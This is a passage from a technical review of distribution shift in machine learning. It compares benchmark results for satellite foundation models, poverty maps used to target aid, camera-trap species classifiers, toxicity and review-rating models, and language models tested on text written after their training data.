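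Each model also ran only once. In a second task, mapping crop types, SatMAE's average overlap with the true crop areas was 46% in Iowa and 3% in Minnesota, and the researchers were still checking whether an error in the class numbering had caused the difference. No model correctly identified any winter wheat, a rare crop, in any state where it was tested, but a lack of training examples could explain that even without a distribution shift.

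López-Cifuentes, Martínez-Ferrer and Bravo Pérez-Villar (2026), in *ANALEMMA*, used a more careful design but did not study regional shift. They ran every model three times under fixed rules on six datasets, four of them European, and included an ordinary network with no pretraining. With one composite image per month, that network ranked above every foundation model except the TESSERA family and OlmoEarth v1.3-Base. On German forest plots, its score for recognising trees rose from 37.1 with a single date to 69.5 with monthly images from the whole year. Pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. TESSERA led the ordinary network on those plots by 22.4 points with 1% of the labels and by 6.5 with all of them.

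The same benchmark shows how much scores depend on the location of the test land. On a crop map of Austria, López-Cifuentes and colleagues first assigned individual fields to training or test, then separated the two by strips of land. Scores were 7 to 23 points lower with the strips, and three pairs of models swapped ranks, although the two best models were only 2.8 points apart. Neighbouring fields share soil and weather, so a test field beside a training field closely resembles the training data.

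*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) supplies the baseline that the crop study lacks. It compares a model's performance on paired datasets, one with a shift in place, time, scale, sensor or source and one without. Across 11 tasks, eight satellite foundation models did about 20% worse under the shift, though some of that drop may arise because the shifted dataset in a pair can be harder in itself. General image models and models trained only on labelled data were about as robust, so there is no sign here that pretraining on satellite images makes models more robust to these shifts.

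Larger geographic shifts appear to hurt performance more. In *MMEarth-Bench*, Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) kept all of Africa out of training for five tasks, including estimating soil acidity and plant biomass, and all eight pretrained models they tested generalized poorly to it. Some of the gap may arise because the tasks are harder in Africa than in the comparison set, a random sample from other continents. Performance improved when the models adapted to unlabelled test images by reconstructing other data about the same place, such as elevation and climate.

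*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) cites studies in which foundation models reached an R² near 0.80 for corn and soybean in the United States. In Argentina and sub-Saharan Africa, their accuracy fell sharply, and they did no better than simple baselines. In other studies it cites, fine-tuning with labels from the new region restored accuracy.

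WorldCereal, a global crop-mapping project, had more encouraging results. *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025) reports that Presto, a foundation model fine-tuned for the project, generalized well across places and years. Its fine-tuning labels came from around the world, so fewer places were probably unfamiliar to the model.

### Which model is best?

A user would normally choose among these models by published accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ranking of 16 models holds under simulated clouds, sensor noise and motion blur. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. Under moderate cloud, τ was 0.39, so about 83 of the 120 pairs kept their order. Under moderate sensor noise, τ was 0.05, so the original ranking was almost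 useless for predicting the order of the models under noise.

The models also remained too confident. Average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% under moderate cloud. On two datasets where all models received the same colour images, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 2 points to 44 for the satellite models and 25 for general ones. A classifier can't be expected to recognise land hidden by cloud, but its confidence should fall. Low confidence had revealed where a model was failing on the tumour slides, but here users who set aside low-confidence predictions would still keep many wrong ones. Lehmann and colleagues say their simulations approximate real shifts and do not replace them, so these figures don't predict how the models would perform in a new country.

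Published scores can differ even without a shift. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers and found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported scores for the same model on the same test with nominally the same method. In half of these cases the scores were within 0.1 points of each other, but in 47 they differed by at least 5 points and in 18 by at least 10. One model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another on mapping cashew plantations. The papers give too little detail to establish why. A drop of 10 points between papers is therefore weak evidence of a shift unless the same team ran both tests in the same way.

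### Deciding who receives aid

Aid agencies could use poverty maps to choose which places to help, but a model with a high R² can still misclassify many places. Pettersson and colleagues set a poverty line at 20 on a wealth index from 0 to 100. Their model placed 20% of the poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13% of the others below it. The test areas were absent from the training data, but the model had generally trained on other areas in the same countries, so these error rates don't include the full loss of accuracy from moving to a new country.

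Pettersson and colleagues also computed a range for each neighbourhood, designed to contain the true value 90% of the time. The median range was 28.7 points wide. Around average wealth, a range that wide runs from households with basic floors and few durable goods to households with televisions and refrigerators.

They propose using the map to classify a neighbourhood only if its whole range lies on one side of the poverty line, and sending a survey team otherwise. They used labelled neighbourhoods to adjust the ranges so that at most 5% of poor neighbourhoods, and at most 5% of the others, would be misclassified. The method could then classify 69% of neighbourhoods. In simulations for 17 countries, each with no training data from that country, a version of this approach delivered more aid per eligible recipient than surveying every neighbourhood or giving aid to all of them.

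The error limit holds only if the neighbourhoods used for the adjustment resemble those where the agency uses the map. Even then, it applies to the average error rate, so some groups can have error rates above the limit.

Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, looked for groups of this kind among 13,985 small administrative divisions in Sri Lanka. Their model, which used mobile phone and satellite data, identified 83% of the poorest quarter of divisions, compared with 45% for night lights alone. Its errors were 10.8% larger in divisions that differed from their neighbours, so an agency using the map could easily miss a poor settlement surrounded by richer ones. Testing on randomly chosen divisions instead of whole held-out districts raised the share identified by 4.1 percentage points. Even the lower figure may be too high,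 because the researchers could not confirm that the image features were trained without labels from the test districts.

The 83% also refers to poverty in possessions, which is not the same as low consumption. Of the 25 larger districts with the most consumption poverty, the index of possessions identified only 17, so a map that reproduced the index perfectly would still miss eight.

This difference matters more as a map ages. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poverty Mapping* that pandemics, inflation and conflict can change poverty faster than surveys record it. A family that loses its income may keep the same roof and television for years, so neither a satellite image nor an index of possessions would show the loss at first. Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in each region where an agency uses such a map, repeated as conditions change. In most African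 countries, at least four years pass between national surveys of consumption or assets, according to Koh and colleagues, so an agency would often have to pay for its own.

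## Wildlife cameras and online text

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when heat or movement sets it off. Ecologists use these cameras to find out which animals live in a place. A large project can collect millions of pictures, so ecologists rely on image classifiers to identify the species.

A wildlife camera stays in one place, so the same trees and rocks appear in thousands of its pictures, and the same few species tend to walk past. If most pictures from one camera show zebras, a model can label them correctly in training by recognising the acacia behind them. It can then fail on pictures from other cameras, where the acacia is missing or a buffalo stands in front of a similar one. Classifiers for tumour slides can fail in the same way when they rely on signs of which hospital a slide came from.

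### New cameras

iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset in WILDS, has 182 species. Koh and colleagues trained a model on pictures from more than 200 cameras, then tested it on other days at those cameras and on cameras absent from training. Their main score was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare leopard counts as much as a common antelope. Macro F1 was 47.0 at the known cameras and 31.0 at the new ones.

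Accuracy fell much less than macro F1, from 75.7% to 71.6%, which suggests the model mostly got worse at rarer species. But a second group of new cameras had lower accuracy (62.7%) and a higher macro F1 (37.4), partly because fewer of its pictures were empty. Accuracy at one set of new cameras is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at another. Koh and colleagues did not use a fixed test set here, but they split the cameras at random.

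Other datasets show larger drops in accuracy. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a study of Parks Canada images in which the best model scored 95.6% at the training locations and 68.7% at unseen ones. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) adapted CLIP to African camera-trap images. The adapted model scored 84.77% on African images and 16.17% on American ones. The two continents also have different species, so the change of scenery can't account for the whole drop.

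Developers still publish scores from tests at the sites where they collected training images. Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, report a mean average precision of 0.984, out of a possible 1, for a detector of British mammals and birds. The test and training images came from the same pool of sites, and the researchers leave testing at new sites to future work.

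Cropping images to the animal can reduce the influence of the background. MegaDetector, a widely used general detector, locates the animals, and a second model then identifies the species in each cropped image. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, compared this two-stage design with others on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which came from the regional models' training data.

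| Model | Found an animal | Named the right species |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA (regional, two stages) | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| YOLOv10x (regional, one stage) | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x (regional, one stage) | 75.5% | 54.7% |
| SpeciesNet (global, two stages) | 97.7% | 53.0% |

The three regional models learned to identify species from the same data, so a lack of local examples can't explain why the one-stage models did so much worse. The one-stage models learned to find animals from the regional images alone, whereas MegaDetector had trained on millions of images from many projects.

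SpeciesNet did badly for another reason. In 31.7% of images it gave a correct but broader label, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo. Fergus counted these answers as wrong because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. When it named a species, SpeciesNet was right 93.6% of the time. An ecologist who can sort the broader labels by hand may find it more useful than its 53.0% score suggests.

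### One camera over time

Many ecologists keep a camera in one place for months or years and want their species-recognition model to remain accurate there. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called StreamTrap. It covers 546 cameras from 17 datasets, and each camera has more than 1,000 images spanning at least six months. The benchmark divides each camera's images into 30-day intervals and merges intervals that have too few. At each step, a model may train on everything the camera has recorded so far and is then tested on the next interval.

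Jeon and colleagues started with BioCLIP 2, a foundation model that can recognise more than 800,000 species. Without any local training, it exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras but scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. An ecologist with a camera in the second group would probably want to train the model on local images. The researchers tried this at 20 cameras, chosen to cover a wide range of starting accuracies.

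| Model | Average accuracy at 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without local training | 75.8% |
| Plain retraining on the camera's past images | 53.2% |
| Improved retraining on the camera's past images | 82.2% |
| Improved retraining on images from all intervals, including later ones | 90.4% |

Plain retraining made the model worse at every one of the 20 cameras. At one of them, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%.

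One cause is the shortage of images of rare species. A camera records only the animals that walk past it, and on average the two most common species make up about 71% of its images, while the two rarest have about 49 images between them. A model trained on such data learns to favour the common species and can become worse at recognising the others. Jeon and colleagues checked whether this happens even without a change over time by training with the plain method on images from all intervals at each camera. The resulting models still did worse than BioCLIP 2 without this training at 214 of the 546 cameras.

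The improved recipe changes only a small set of added weights, which protects the model's earlier knowledge, and corrects for the number of images per species. For an image of species *y*, the training loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{s_y}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{s_c}}$$

where $s_c$ is the model's score for species *c* and $n_c$ is the number of training images of that species. Suppose a camera has 90 images of deer and 10 of foxes. If the model gives both species the same score on a fox image, the formula makes the probability of a fox only 10%. Training therefore has to raise the fox score well above the deer score. In use, the model drops the counts and compares the scores directly, so it no longer favours deer just because they are common. Each half of the recipe alone improved accuracy by less than one point over plain retraining in a test with images from all intervals. Together they helped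 a lot.

The other cause is that the scene changes. Plants grow, the light shifts with the seasons, and animals migrate. Jeon and colleagues measured the change in species by adding up how much each species' share of images changed from one interval to the next, then averaging these sums over the camera's whole record. If deer go from 80% of images to 50% and foxes from 20% to 50%, the sum is 0.6. Two example cameras averaged 0.12 and 0.77. This measure does not include changes in the background.

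The 8.2-point difference between the last two rows of the table is a rough estimate of how much changes over time lower performance. But the model in the last row was also trained on more images, which probably explains some of the difference.

Jeon and colleagues write that the improved recipe consistently beats the untrained model, but in their results it did worse at five of the 20 cameras. Four of those five were among the six where BioCLIP 2 had started above 84%. The largest gains, of 20 to 27 points, came at cameras where it had started below 70%. Knowing the starting accuracy would therefore help an ecologist decide whether to retrain, but measuring it requires labelled images. The model's confidence predicted starting accuracy only moderately well. Simple rules for deciding when to update a model did about as well as guessing.

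The test conditions also differ from ordinary use. These scores weight every species equally, so a retrained model that labels nearly every animal a deer would score badly even if most of the images do show deer. The fall to 53.2% probably overstates the problem for someone counting common animals, but not for someone looking for rare ones. MegaDetector had already cropped the images to the animals, and Jeon and colleagues used only its confident detections, so animals it missed don't count as errors and less of the changing background remains. The model was also limited to species known to occur at each camera, so a species that arrives unexpectedly would be harder to recognise.

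### Placement, sensor and region

A new camera usually changes several things at once, including the view, the equipment and the animals. In *SATOYAMACT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) collected 12,642 cropped images from three places in Japan and divided them in several ways to separate these changes. The images from Mie are from photographs, while those from Wakayama and Shizuoka are from video. About 76% of all the images are infrared and were taken at night.

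Wakayama was the hardest region for every model. The table compares a simple classifier built on the fixed output of BioCLIP (an earlier version of BioCLIP 2) with another image network that the researchers fully fine-tuned. All the tests use images of five common species from Wakayama.

| Training images | Simple classifier | Fully fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from Mie and video from Shizuoka | 59.3% | 72.5% |
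| Video from Shizuoka | 53.1% | 72.2% |
| Video from the other camera positions in Wakayama | 47.2–76.0% | 78.4–97.5% |

The ranges in the last row cover seven camera positions, each tested in turn. Removing the photographs from training did not help, so the mismatch between photographs and video is unlikely to be the main problem. The fine-tuned network did better at all seven positions when trained at other positions in Wakayama than when trained in other regions. This suggests that something about the region matters and that the images are not simply too hard. The simple classifier did not clearly benefit from local training, so a study that used it alone could have missed the effect.

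Regional differences in which animals are common probably explain part of the effect. Raccoon dogs are the most common in Mie, deer and macaques in Shizuoka, and deer and wild boar in Wakayama. Models trained elsewhere sometimes classified Wakayama's boar, hares and raccoon dogs as deer with 97–99% confidence. Poor labels are a less likely explanation, since two experts agreed about as often on the Wakayama images as on those from Shizuoka.

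Inoshita and colleagues tested four models, and each scored 16 to 27 points lower in Wakayama than its average in the other two regions. They conclude that better models don't solve most of the problem. But changing the simple classifier's input from BioCLIP to DINOv2, a general image model, raised its accuracy in Wakayama from 59.3% to 80.3%. That 21-point gain is larger than the remaining gap between Wakayama and the other regions.

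The dataset also isolates the effect of light. A model trained to recognise deer in daytime colour images found 63% of the deer in infrared images. A model trained on infrared images found 75% of the deer in daytime images. A score from daytime images is therefore not a reliable guide for a farmer who wants to know which animals eat the crops at night.

### Comments and reviews

CivilComments, another WILDS dataset, contains 450,000 comments on online articles. The task is to decide whether a comment is toxic. Koh and colleagues split the comments that mention each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, into toxic and non-toxic, which gave 16 overlapping groups. The ordinary model classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in its worst group.

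This is a subpopulation shift, because every group appears in the training data. Koh and colleagues could therefore try to fix it by giving some groups more weight. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimization, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights and $L_g$ is its average loss on group *g*. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%, while accuracy over all comments fell to 89.9%.

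Most of the gain was possible without using the identity groups. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and giving the toxic and non-toxic classes equal weight raised accuracy on the worst group to 69.2%. CORAL and IRM, two methods that try to make a model rely on patterns that hold across groups, reached 65.6% and 66.3%, but Koh and colleagues attribute these gains to the balanced sampling in their versions of the methods.

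Giving a group more weight can't help in the same way when the test data come from a camera or hospital absent from training. On the other nine WILDS datasets, Koh and colleagues report 25 results for these three methods, and only one was better than ordinary training. CORAL raised macro F1 on iWildCam from 31.0 to 32.8, while Group DRO lowered it to 23.9. In the newer Japanese data, Group DRO also did worse than ordinary training in Wakayama, scoring 71.0% against 72.4% with full fine-tuning and 19 classes.

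Even with toxic and non-toxic comments balanced, the model wrongly flagged about 28% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people, compared with 7% of those that mention Christians. Some groups may have noisier labels because people may disagree more often about whether comments about them are toxic, but there were too few comments per group to check this by training a separate model on each. Sending uncertain comments to a human moderator may not help either. Koh and colleagues cite work in which letting a model abstain when unsure worsened its results for minority groups.

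In the Amazon dataset, a model predicts a review's star rating from its text and is tested on users absent from training. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but for the user at the tenth percentile it was 53.8%. Some of this gap is chance, since each user has only 75 test reviews. If the model were equally accurate for every user, the tenth percentile would still be 65.4%. Accuracy was only about three points higher for users who were in the training data, and it varied almost as much among them, with an average of 74.7% and a tenth percentile of 57.3%. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences between users, some of whom may write reviews that give little hint of their rating.

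Changes over time also had small effects. Reviews are so plentiful that Koh and colleagues could train one model on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 and another on reviews from 2014 to 2018, then test both on the later years. The model trained on older reviews scored at most 1.1 points lower in any year. On Yelp, the largest gap was about three points.

In a test across product categories, a model trained on reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics scored 75.2% on clothing reviews, compared with 83.0% for a model trained on clothing. The gap was two points for pet supplies, and smaller or absent for most other categories. However, some of the comparison models had much less training data, which could hide a larger effect.

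### Text written after training

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares language models pretrained on text from different years. The models did best on text from years close to their training data, and their performance dropped more when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older.

Models sometimes fail on new material because they lack facts about it. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models check citations. Four of nine models had false-positive rates 35 to 62 percentage points higher on papers from 2024 and 2025 than on earlier papers. Many of the newer papers appeared after the models' training data ended. But more recent training data did not reliably help. The model with the latest training data had one of the highest false-positive rates.

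In other cases the correct answer changes, which is called concept drift. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a test of eight language models on medical questions where new evidence had changed the correct answer. The models often gave the outdated answer because older literature dominated their training data. Adding a few recent papers may not be enough to fix this, and *Temporal Generalization* (2025) notes that retraining large models frequently is too expensive to be practical.

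Whether researchers see a drop can also depend on how they write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight models on scientific papers spanning 26 months. Accuracy fell on papers published after the models' training data ended when the questions were fill-in-the-blank, but not when a language model had written questions from the same papers. A drop that earlier work had found on a programming benchmark also disappeared when a language model reworded the problems, although the solutions stayed the same.
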